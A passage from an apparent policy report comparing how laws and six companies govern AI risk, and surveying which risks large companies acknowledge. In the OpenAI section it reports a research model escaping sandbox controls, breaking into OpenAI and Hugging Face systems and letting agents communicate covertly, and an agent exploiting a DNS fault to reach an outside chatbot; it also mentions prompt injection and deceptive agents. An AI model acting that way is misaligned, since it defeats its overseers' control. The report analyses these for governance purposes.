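Discrimination law already covers that tool, because an employer can't excuse unequal treatment by blaming its software. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The agency alleged that the company's recruitment software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

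Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a company that deploys a high-risk system will also have to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system appears dangerous, the company must stop using it and tell the developer and the authorities. These modest duties to keep control of an AI system apply whether or not it uses personal data.

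Some deployers will also have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a high-risk AI system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* gives the text of the duty, which covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. Article 27 is not on the list of duties that carry the €15 million fine, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends mostly on national law.

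The water company will probably need an assessment for its CV tool, because hiring is a high-risk use and supplying water is a public service. It won't need one for the coding agent, because Article 27 exempts AI used in critical infrastructure, which includes the water supply. Like the privacy team's form, Article 27 therefore covers the applicants' rights but not the risk to the pumps.

Other parts of the AI Act may cover the pumps. An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of the water supply, and the 2026 amendments confirm that this includes components whose failure would endanger people's health. If the supplier sold the agent for ordinary programming and the water company used it on the pumps, Article 25 could give the company a developer's duties. The company would then have to run a risk-management process, design in human oversight and test the agent's resistance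 to attack. It is debatable whether a tool that repairs pump programs is itself a safety component, so the company's lawyers might reasonably advise that these rules do not apply.

Cybersecurity law is less ambiguous. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires larger water suppliers to manage the security of their computer systems, and the biggest can face fines of €10 million or 2% of turnover. But a company would normally give that duty to its security team. When a privacy review omits sabotage, it may therefore be because the law has divided the work between departments.

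### Who answers for dangerous capabilities

Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, such risks arise from a model's most powerful capabilities and could spread widely, for example to public health or security. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

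The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice turns these duties into procedures. Developers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-offence; and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs the chapter must write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and report its test results to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body. It must also assign responsibility for these risks at several levels of the company, so European rules already influence who oversees them. The code is voluntary, but European Parliament Research notes that the Commission treats it as a practical way to comply while there are no formal standards for these models.

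SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident might involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks.

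New York adopted the same revenue threshold when it amended its RAISE Act, according to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version was signed in March 2026 and that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules. Illinois has a similar law. Federal opposition could weaken all three laws, because a December 2025 presidential order told agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a light national standard, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

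None of these rules requires an ordinary deployer to check for dangerous capabilities. Article 55 applies only to developers, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the RAISE Act does not regulate deployers as a separate class. This division is sensible, since most deployers could not test the models.

The division works only if developers' safeguards work. IAPP reports that in spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce feasible plans for attacks that would harm national security and the economy. A company that gives thousands of employees access to such a model could at least monitor for abuse, but the rules on catastrophic risk don't require it. The newest American proposals also focus on developers. They would require companies to disclose how far AI is automating their AI research.

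Deployers face one new rule on misuse. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic, non-consensual sexual images of identifiable people. A developer can break the ban by failing to put reasonable safeguards in a general image generator, but a deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, which *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives as the limit for prohibited practices in general. The Act's heaviest penalty for misuse therefore applies to misuse that violates an identifiable person's privacy.

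For the largest developers, however, fines do not explain priorities well. Several of them published safety frameworks for dangerous capabilities in 2023, two years before Article 55 applied. At the time, they already faced large fines under the GDPR but none for neglecting the risks those frameworks covered. They may have been anticipating new laws, protecting their reputations or acting on their founders' beliefs.

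### Privacy enforcement against AI products

A maximum fine matters little if regulators rarely impose it or courts overturn it. In the best-known case, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, told people too little about it, failed to report a data breach properly and had no way to check users' ages.

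OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision. *Establish, Then Escape?* explains that the judges ruled only on which authority had jurisdiction, not on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The EU had recognised OpenAI's Irish office by the time the Garante issued its fine, so the court held that the case belonged to Ireland. The article casts doubt on whether Ireland could punish conduct from before the office existed. If it could not, no authority could. When the ruling came out, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal.

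In July 2026 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that the company had produced its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) late and had weak protections for children. The fine is small, and a court could still overturn it.

Regulators have had more effect by restricting products. In early 2025, after people had downloaded the chatbot DeepSeek millions of times within days, the Garante restricted the use of Italians' data by the two Chinese companies that run it (Garante Privacy, 2026). The restriction was still in place in March 2026. Under pressure from the Irish regulator, Meta delayed training AI on Europeans' public posts by almost a year, then went ahead with clearer notices and an easier way to object. X permanently stopped using some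 Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok after the same regulator took it to court.

A chief executive who remembers these cases has reason to listen to a privacy officer, even though OpenAI's €15 million fine did not last, because losing the Italian market or a year of training data could cost more. But the risk that a model might help hackers would not have given the same regulators grounds under the GDPR to stop Meta from training it, so their interventions still direct attention towards personal data.

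The cost of compliance suggests that companies don't respond to fines alone. Mills reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, so ten systems would cost up to €404,000. To justify spending that much solely to avoid a €15 million fine, compliance would have to reduce the chance of the fine by at least 2.7 percentage points. Few fines for AI are on record, so a company that considered only the fine might decide not to comply. Lawsuits, customers' demands and the threat of a ban give companies other reasons to comply.

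### When paperwork counts as compliance

Even when the law directs a company's attention to a risk, the company may document the risk without reducing it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this argument, known as symbolic compliance, from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left employers unsure what they had to do. They responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaints procedures, which personnel managers promoted as legal requirements.

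Courts then began to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues examined more than 1,000 federal court opinions for *When Organizations Rule* (2011) and found that judges deferred to these structures more over time, so employers had in effect helped write the standard that judges applied to them.

The legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman applied the argument to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Companies turn broad legal duties into privacy policies, consent boxes, impact assessments and audit trails, often with software from compliance vendors. Regulators who accept these documents encourage companies to produce more. On this view, a privacy team may document privacy risks more thoroughly than misuse without managing them any better.

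The AI Act leaves some room for symbolic compliance. A deployer can reuse parts of its DPIA in the fundamental rights assessment, and the AI Office has to produce a questionnaire for the assessment, possibly with an automated tool. This avoids duplication, but the water company could also paste in a paragraph about applicants' rights, tick the remaining boxes and never test whether its CV tool rejects qualified women. Rules on dangerous capabilities have a similar weakness, because a developer that must follow its published safety framework has a reason to commit to little in it.

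Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews with leading privacy officers suggest otherwise, since those officers had done more than the letter of the law required. Their later book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), compared companies in the United States and four European countries. It found that privacy officers in the United States and Germany were influential and closely involved in business decisions, while those in France and Spain focused more narrowly on legal compliance. Germany, France and Spain all had to implement the same EU directive, so its text cannot explain the difference between them, although their national laws and regulators might.

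Both sides start from the premise that the law is vague. Edelman and Waldman show how vagueness lets a company substitute paperwork for results, while Bamberger and Mulligan show how it lets a determined privacy officer demand more than paperwork. The two sides also interviewed different people. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed engineers and other product staff as well as privacy leaders, and found that the leaders' ambitions often failed to reach the people designing products. A privacy officer may sincerely want to go further than the law requires while the company's engineers do the minimum. If so, the officer's power over product decisions matters more than the name of the department.

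### Separating the law from the department

The legal explanation and the location explanation make different predictions:

| What changes | If the law sets priorities | If the department matters |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar companies under the same law have different lead departments | They review the same risks | They review different risks |
| A company moves AI governance while the law stays the same | Its reviews stay the same | Its reviews change |
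| The law changes while the department stays the same | Reviews change in line with the new duties | Reviews change less, or mainly on paper |

The cleanest test would compare, say, two German insurers of similar size that use the same chatbot, one where the privacy team is in charge of AI and one where IT is. Both would be subject to the same laws, and neither would have built the model. If the IT-led insurer asked whether fraudsters could use the chatbot to take over customers' accounts and the privacy-led insurer didn't, the law could not explain the difference. A researcher would need to see the reviews and what each insurer changed afterwards, because symbolic compliance could make their documents look alike even if their practices differed.

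The December 2027 deadline for the high-risk rules offers another test. These rules cover unpredictable behaviour and attacks by outsiders as well as bias, so they give privacy teams legal reasons to look beyond personal data. If privacy-led companies start testing for these problems shortly before the deadline, the law was probably a major reason they hadn't done so earlier. If they add questions about these problems to their forms but run no new tests, that would support Waldman's account.

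The two explanations can both be true. Privacy lawyers probably respond to a new legal duty faster than engineers do, and engineers may worry about a pump failure that no law mentions. Two companies under the same law would then manage different risks because different departments are in charge, but changing the law might still be the easiest way to get the privacy-led company to consider pump failures.

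## Who oversees AI in six companies

Researchers can seldom compare the internal reviews of two similar companies, but several large companies have publicly described how they oversee AI. At IBM, Mastercard, Randstad and Meta, AI oversight grew out of privacy or legal teams. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI models, run separate safety processes for severe risks. This section compares the six companies by who leads oversight, what triggers a review, which risks the company's documents name, who can stop a project, and whom the lead reports to.

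Companies' published accounts of who oversees their AI describe how the oversight is meant to work, and may make it look better than it is. An organisation chart can show a committee with power over every AI project even if that committee meets only twice a year and has never rejected one. IBM, Mastercard and Randstad supplied their own case studies for IAPP's 2025 report on AI governance, and a company whose oversight had failed would have had little reason to volunteer.

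### IBM

IBM's researchers discovered early on that AI systems could be biased and hard to explain. The company gave its chief privacy office the job of making sure that IBM developed and used AI responsibly. The office later took on other emerging technologies too, so IBM renamed it the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology.

The office expanded the system it had built to track privacy assessments and GDPR compliance so that it also covers AI. A core team of project managers and specialists in software, law and compliance runs the process, and compliance specialists in the business units help to assess new AI systems. IAPP's description does not limit these assessments to systems that use personal data. If the process works that way in practice, a coding agent like the water company's would get a review at IBM. IAPP does not list the assessment questions, so it is unclear whether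 the review would cover the pumps.

IBM's separate AI Ethics Board, with members from several disciplines, makes decisions about policy and practice. In a November report on the board's first five years, IBM (2024) identified Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, as co-chair. According to *Christina Montgomery*, an undated Tapestry Networks biography, she also leads IBM's worldwide privacy, data and AI governance programme. She had earlier been the company's cybersecurity counsel, so she had professional experience of thinking about attackers as well as data.

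IBM's website now describes a Responsible Technology Board that oversees how the company develops, deploys and uses AI and other emerging technologies. This appears to be the AI Ethics Board renamed, so the basic structure is probably still in place in 2026.

IBM builds AI models as well as using them, so its list of risks matters more than a retailer's. The case study mentions bias and a lack of transparency but not weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It is only a page long, so the omission is weak evidence that IBM neglects those risks. IBM also expects to need more staff with red-teaming skills, which suggests that its privacy-led office sees attacks on AI systems as part of its job. IAPP does not identify anyone who can cancel a project, or the executive the head of the office reports to.

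### Mastercard

Mastercard's privacy and data strategy teams worked together to prepare for the GDPR and saw early on that the company would need rules for AI. In 2022, after the teams had cooperated closely for almost five years, the company combined their work in a central AI governance programme. The core team includes lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists, so "privacy-led" describes the programme's origins better than its current team.

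Mastercard's team screens AI projects from every department, then concentrates on higher-risk cases that use personal information or may affect people, society or the company's reputation. This test is much broader than the usual privacy trigger. For example, a coding agent that could cut off a city's water would qualify because it may affect people, even if it used no customer data.

But the wider test relies on the screener to see the connection, which is harder than spotting personal information in a project description.

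Mastercard brings in experts from other teams according to the risks that the process has identified. For instance, the team calls an intellectual property lawyer if a project raises an intellectual property question, and it can call on cybersecurity or antitrust staff in the same way. This saves specialists' time, but security engineers can't help spot a security risk if they join only after someone else has noticed it. The team generally works closely with corporate security, which may reduce this problem.

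Potentially high-risk projects go to the AI and Data Council, a group of senior leaders from different departments. The chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer chair it jointly. EFDPO's two officers wanted different people to promote AI and to check it, and a shared chair can give both a leading role. If the co-chairs disagree, it matters who has the last word. IAPP describes the council and the core team as advising departments on how to reduce risks, and it mentions no veto.

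Mastercard also has reasons to look beyond privacy that are unrelated to its choice of department. Its payment systems have always attracted criminals, and financial regulation has accustomed it to formal risk management. Its AI review is part of the company's wider risk framework. A privacy team at a clothing retailer might copy the council and the screening process without Mastercard's experience of fraud. The description of Mastercard's structure dates from April 2025, so titles and membership may have changed.

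### Randstad

At the recruitment company Randstad, a joint legal and data-protection department runs AI governance, working closely with the data ethics function. In 2018 the department was the first to notice that more advanced analytics and machine learning might have legal consequences. It brought in the IT department, and together they wrote AI principles in 2019, before most companies outside the technology industry had any.

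IAPP observes that the first department at Randstad to raise AI governance with senior management became responsible for it. Nobody seems to have compared the company's AI risks and then picked the department best able to manage them. That makes the case slightly more useful as evidence of how the choice of department affects which risks a company manages. However, lawyers may have noticed the issue first because Randstad's main AI risks were legal.

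Three groups share the work. A working group handles daily operations. An AI steering committee sets the direction, makes the main decisions about AI use and confirms changes to the company's AI policy. It also examines uses that cross borders, where laws and cultural expectations differ. A Data Ethics Advisory Board examines ethical questions at the steering committee's request or on its own initiative. Because the board can start its own inquiries, it may be better able to raise a danger that the lawyers had missed, although its title suggests that it can only advise.

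In IAPP's survey, 49% of respondents at organisations working on AI governance said their organisation had an AI governance committee. Those respondents were less likely to complain that AI governance lacked a clear mandate. A committee may help clarify the mandate, or companies may set one up only after they have settled who is responsible.

The main risk in the case study is unfair or unlawful treatment of job applicants. Randstad places people in jobs, so a department that concentrates on hiring has its priorities largely right. The case study does not mention misuse, which could hurt the same applicants. For example, a fraudster might use AI to impersonate a Randstad recruiter and collect people's bank details. Like Mastercard's, the account dates from April 2025. It does not specify who the department's head reports to.

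### Meta

The US Federal Trade Commission shaped Meta's review process. In 2019 it announced a $5 billion penalty against the company, then called Facebook, for breaking an earlier promise about users' privacy. The accompanying order required the company to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product, service or practice before launch and to document its decisions. It also required compliance officers whom only a privacy committee of independent directors could remove. This protection resembles the DPO's, but it comes from an order against one company.

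A change to a product therefore triggers the review, even if no engineer has recognised an unusual use of personal data, so the process covers far more projects than a typical DPIA would. Once Meta had a checkpoint that every product had to pass, it could use it to review other risks. By 2025 the company's risk reviews also covered harm to young users, violent content, misinformation and AI safety.

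In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Previously, human reviewers had to approve product changes. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. But the documents showed that the company was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation as it moved away from manual reviews.

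Automation might improve the reviews if it lets staff spend a week on a dangerous product instead of approving minor changes, such as a button's colour. But a questionnaire can identify only the risks its designers thought of, and a product team in a hurry has a reason to describe its work as routine. Meta's organisation chart might not show the change to automated reviews, because the same department could be in charge before and after it.

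Meta also develops large AI models. In February 2025 it published a framework for their most severe risks, covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. So Meta did consider dangerous capabilities while running a large privacy-based review, but it handled them separately rather than just adding them to the existing questionnaire.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's safety process starts from what a model can do. The company's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, gives a central role to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

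A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company intends to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It covers the four risks that the EU code requires developers to consider. OpenAI has defined capability tiers for three of them. In the lowest cyber tier, a model offers about as much help as public sources or assists with known methods of attack. In the highest, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

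OpenAI's work on the other risks is less advanced. It calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has no developed tiers for manipulation, a risk it expects to manage mainly by monitoring models after release. If a model's remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI commits not to deploy it without further safeguards.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026 the company concluded Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That rating required stronger safeguards, whether or not the model handled personal data.

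In November 2026 OpenAI explained its safeguards for three stages in a model's life: research, internal use, and public release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes for the research stage, which are closed computing environments that limit what a model can reach. During internal use the company relies more on behavioural tests and close monitoring. After release it also has to guard against customers who want to do harm.

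An OpenAI model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage. In the research stage, monitoring software calls security staff and automatically halts the job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

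OpenAI tightened these rules after losing control of a research model during an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026. The model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also turned an internal service for storing software components into a message board for agents that were not supposed to contact each other. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and staff began treating the problem as a security incident the next day.

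The incident exposed a possible gap in OpenAI's rules for when safeguards apply. The Frontier Governance Framework covers released models and, in some cases, models used internally. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, which no OpenAI model had officially reached in July. OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible, so neither document clearly required strong safeguards for it. A process triggered by release can miss a model that does damage in the laboratory, just as a process triggered by the use of personal data can miss the coding agent.

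OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. But on 20 September, an agent in training exploited a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person started checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

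OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run. This would move the review to before release. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

Privacy staff have no visible role in these decisions. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions an information security and privacy programme, which protects customer data, training data and the models. Its list of people who may propose changes to the framework includes the general counsel, the chief compliance officer and the chief information security officer, but no privacy officer. The framework does not show who the privacy team reports to.

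Lawyers have more influence, because OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the framework and helps decide which ones the company needs. This fits the idea that companies set priorities according to the law, even when technical staff lead the safety work. The framework's four risks don't include privacy or bias, so OpenAI needs another process for those. For example, none of the framework's tiers would apply if a model ranked job applicants unfairly.

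### Anthropic

Anthropic gives one executive particular responsibility for severe risks. Its main safety document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, calls this person the Responsible Scaling Officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 developers and found that only Anthropic described such a position in detail.

Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy, tests of a model's capabilities determined whether it needed stronger safeguards. The capability thresholds concerned weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that could carry out AI research by themselves. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the company could release it. The officer also had to tell the board about policy breaches that posed a material risk. Anthropic revises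 the policy often, so these details may be out of date.

Naming an officer makes it easier to tell who made a decision, but the officer still shares that decision with a chief executive who has to keep up with competitors. The policy did not give privacy staff a role in these decisions or specify where they sat in the company. As at OpenAI, outsiders can see a process for severe risks but must look elsewhere for the process that protects personal data.

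### Gaps in the developers' frameworks

Separate safety processes also have serious weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues assessed the 12 developers' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice from any company on each criterion |
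|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and who checks that the company keeps its promises. It had the widest gap between ordinary and best practice. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance methods from other industries, but that some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If so, developers could fix many of their governance problems without waiting for new research.

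The evaluation found little independent oversight. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Many frameworks also left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and used phrases like "may consider" for steps as important as pausing development.

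A privacy team compares quite well here because most of these developers had not documented any equivalent of the DPO's legal safeguards for the person who might warn of a catastrophe. Mastercard reviews AI within a company-wide risk framework, which is closer to the practice the evaluation recommends. Developers could learn about oversight from such companies, even though the companies' privacy teams could not test the developers' models.

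The frameworks were also weak on some of the risks they exist to manage. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and they tended to test for familiar categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. They mostly described open research questions about loss of control instead of specific safeguards against it. A specialist safety team can therefore miss risks too, though not the same ones as a team that looks only at personal data would miss.

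Stelling and colleagues scored companies on what they had written down, and a company may do more than it promises or break the promises it makes. They also used judgement in choosing criteria and weights, and they compared a young industry with ones that have managed dangerous technology for decades. A score of 20% does not mean that a company manages a fifth of its risks. The evaluation predates OpenAI's 2026 documents, which may deserve a higher score.

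### The White House Accord

A voluntary agreement may fill some of these gaps. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The next day, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the four-point plan centres on internal controls and independent audits.

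The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed on several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out (with SpaceX in place of xAI):

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

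The requirement for an internal team may change little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have people doing this work. An outside auditor could make more of a difference. Meta's privacy order shows that outside pressure can create a lasting process, but that order is legally binding and the accord is not. The auditors also have no deadline to finish their work, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract in December, even if the audit produced no findings for a year.

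The deadlines do not specify which department should house a company's safety team. Meta, for example, could put its team in the organisation that runs its privacy reviews or among the engineers who train its models. If the six companies make different choices, researchers will have a rare chance to compare how different departments handle the same commitments. They would need to see the audits, but the published deadlines do not require anyone to release them.

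### The six companies compared

Only the companies that develop very capable models have processes that deal in detail with dangerous capabilities. Their role as developers explains this at least as well as their specialist safety teams do. Randstad, for example, would still have no powerful model to test if it moved AI governance from its lawyers to its engineers.

Meta and IBM offer a limited comparison, because both develop AI and both built their oversight on privacy work. Meta set up a separate framework for severe risks, while IBM appears to have widened its privacy office's remit. These choices show that a company with a strong privacy team can respond in more than one way, but not which response works better, because the two companies build different models and have published different amounts about them.

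Published accounts describe companies' AI committees more clearly than they describe who has power over AI projects. For IBM, Mastercard and Randstad, IAPP names the groups that discuss AI but not the executives above them, and in two of the three cases it is unclear who could cancel a project. Mastercard's privacy chief co-chairs a council, for example, but the accounts don't explain what happens when a profitable department ignores the council's advice.

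| Company | Who leads | What triggers review | Risks named | Who can stop a project | Whom the lead reports to | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology, alongside an ethics board | New AI systems | Bias, lack of transparency | Not specified | Not specified | 2024 to 2026 |
| Mastercard | Central AI governance team, with a council co-chaired by the chief privacy officer | Screening of AI projects, with a focus on higher-risk cases | Effects on people, society and reputation; use of personal information | Not specified; the council advises | Not specified | April 2025 |
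| Randstad | Joint legal and data-protection department | Not specified | Legal and ethical risks, especially in recruitment | Probably the AI steering committee | Not specified | April 2025 |
| Meta | Privacy and risk review teams | New or modified products | Privacy, harm to young users, harmful content, AI safety | Human reviewers, with many decisions moving to automation | Not specified; a board committee oversees privacy | 2019 to 2025 |
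| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Capability levels and moves between stages | Cyber-offence, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | Company leadership; monitoring software during research | Company leadership, with oversight by a board committee | April 2025 to November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Capability thresholds | Weapons, AI that carries out AI research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified; informs the board of serious breaches | 2025 |

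## Which AI risks large companies acknowledge

Six companies are too few to show which AI risks large companies in general overlook. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for statements about AI risk. The companies acknowledged misuse more often than loss of privacy, but hardly any acknowledged dangerous AI capabilities or loss of control over AI. Saeri and colleagues did not record which department led AI governance, so their results are only indirect evidence on whether privacy teams cause companies to leave out those last two risks.

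### How the researchers searched

The researchers, from MIT and the University of Queensland, selected the 100 companies with the highest stock-market value in December 2025 and another 100 at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including sustainability reports, AI policies and an annual report from every company. In June 2026 they emailed companies to invite corrections, but only 16 of the 173 that received the email replied.

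A program searched the documents for 165 AI-related terms and extracted about 7,000 passages. A language model, GPT-5.2, labelled each passage with whichever of 24 risks it mentioned. A person then reviewed the evidence and decided which risks each company acknowledged. General warnings that did not mention AI, such as "privacy concerns", did not count.

The researchers checked the model's labels against those of human readers on 500 passages. Agreement on whether a passage acknowledged any risk ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a person, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between two people, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The model therefore agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other, but people often disagreed about what counts as an acknowledgement, so small differences between risks mean little.

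### What companies mention

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%.

The table shows the risks that best match privacy and bias harms, misuse, dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Thirteen of the top 100 companies develop general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The last column covers the other 87 companies and is calculated from the published percentages.

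| Group | Risk | Top 100 | Top 1,000 (estimate) | 13 general-purpose developers | Other 87 of the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and bias harms | Discrimination | 41% | 19% | 85% | 34% |
| Privacy and bias harms | Loss of privacy | 26% | 12% | 69% | 20% |
| Misuse | Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16% | 62% | 31% |
| Misuse | Fraud and scams | 29% | 11% | 46% | 26% |
| Misuse | Disinformation and influence | 12% | 4% | 46% | 7% |
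| Dangerous capabilities | Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% | 31% | 0% |
| Loss of control | AI misalignment | 2% | 0.2% | 15% | 0% |

"Misalignment" means that an AI system acts against human goals or values, especially those of its designers or users. Saeri and colleagues also give separate figures for deployers, such as 43% for discrimination and 34% for weapons and cyberattacks. But 96 of the top 100 companies deploy AI, including most of the developers, so we can learn little from those figures about companies that only use AI.

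Large companies acknowledge the risk of misuse. The 87 companies that were not AI developers mentioned weapons and cyberattacks almost as often as discrimination, and more often than loss of privacy. But none of them acknowledged dangerous capabilities or misalignment.

The researchers counted only 4% of companies as acknowledging dangerous capabilities, partly because of how they defined the category. A statement about people using AI as a weapon counts under weapons and cyberattacks. A statement about an AI system's own abilities counts under dangerous capabilities if the harm could come from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. Google's 2024 safety framework contains both kinds of statement. The researchers put its warning about automated cyberattacks under weapons and cyberattacks, and its warning about a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself under dangerous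 capabilities. The other 96 companies may therefore still be aware that AI can help attackers.

### Warnings about outside attackers

Many acknowledgements of misuse concern criminals who might use AI to attack the company, rather than people who might misuse the company's own AI. PepsiCo, for example, warned investors that generative AI could help attackers create new malware. Blackstone, an investment firm, warned that criminals could use AI to impersonate its employees. Either company could publish such a warning without considering how criminals might misuse its own AI.

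Acknowledging security weaknesses in AI systems is a better sign that a company has considered attacks on its own AI. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a document that an AI agent reads, or tamper with a model's training data. Nine of the 13 general-purpose developers acknowledged such weaknesses, but only six of the other 87 companies did. One of the six was Mastercard, whose chief privacy officer co-chairs its AI council.

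Companies' statements about privacy can also be about protecting themselves. Blackstone worried that employees might type confidential information into an AI tool and that competitors could then obtain it. Saeri and colleagues counted this as loss of privacy, although a leaked business plan might not harm any identifiable person. They did not count statements about harm to the company separately from statements about harm to others.

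The type of document helps explain this focus. Annual reports made up 41% of the documents, and American rules require listed companies to describe their main risks in these reports. They are for investors, who want to know what could reduce profits. The people who write them may have little contact with those who review AI projects, so an annual report might describe misuse as a risk even if the privacy team overlooks it in its own reviews.

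### The same gap among developers

Unlike deployers, general-purpose developers can change the models themselves, yet 11 of the 13 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment.

With only 13 developers, a single company changes a result by almost eight percentage points. Many of them are not mainly AI developers, including Apple, the chipmaker AMD and the telecoms company China Mobile. Only Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba had building general-purpose models as their main AI role. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing because they were not publicly traded. The researchers also excluded model cards, the documents that describe individual models, although developers often use them to report safety tests. The true gap in developers' public statements is therefore probably smaller than 85% against 15%.

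Only Alphabet, which owns Google, and IBM acknowledged misalignment. Google said tentatively in its 2024 framework that protecting against misaligned AI "may require additional" components. IBM was more specific, warning in its guide to AI agents that an agent might use deceptive tactics to achieve its goal or compromise its values to work with another agent. IBM was also the only company to acknowledge risks from several AI agents interacting.

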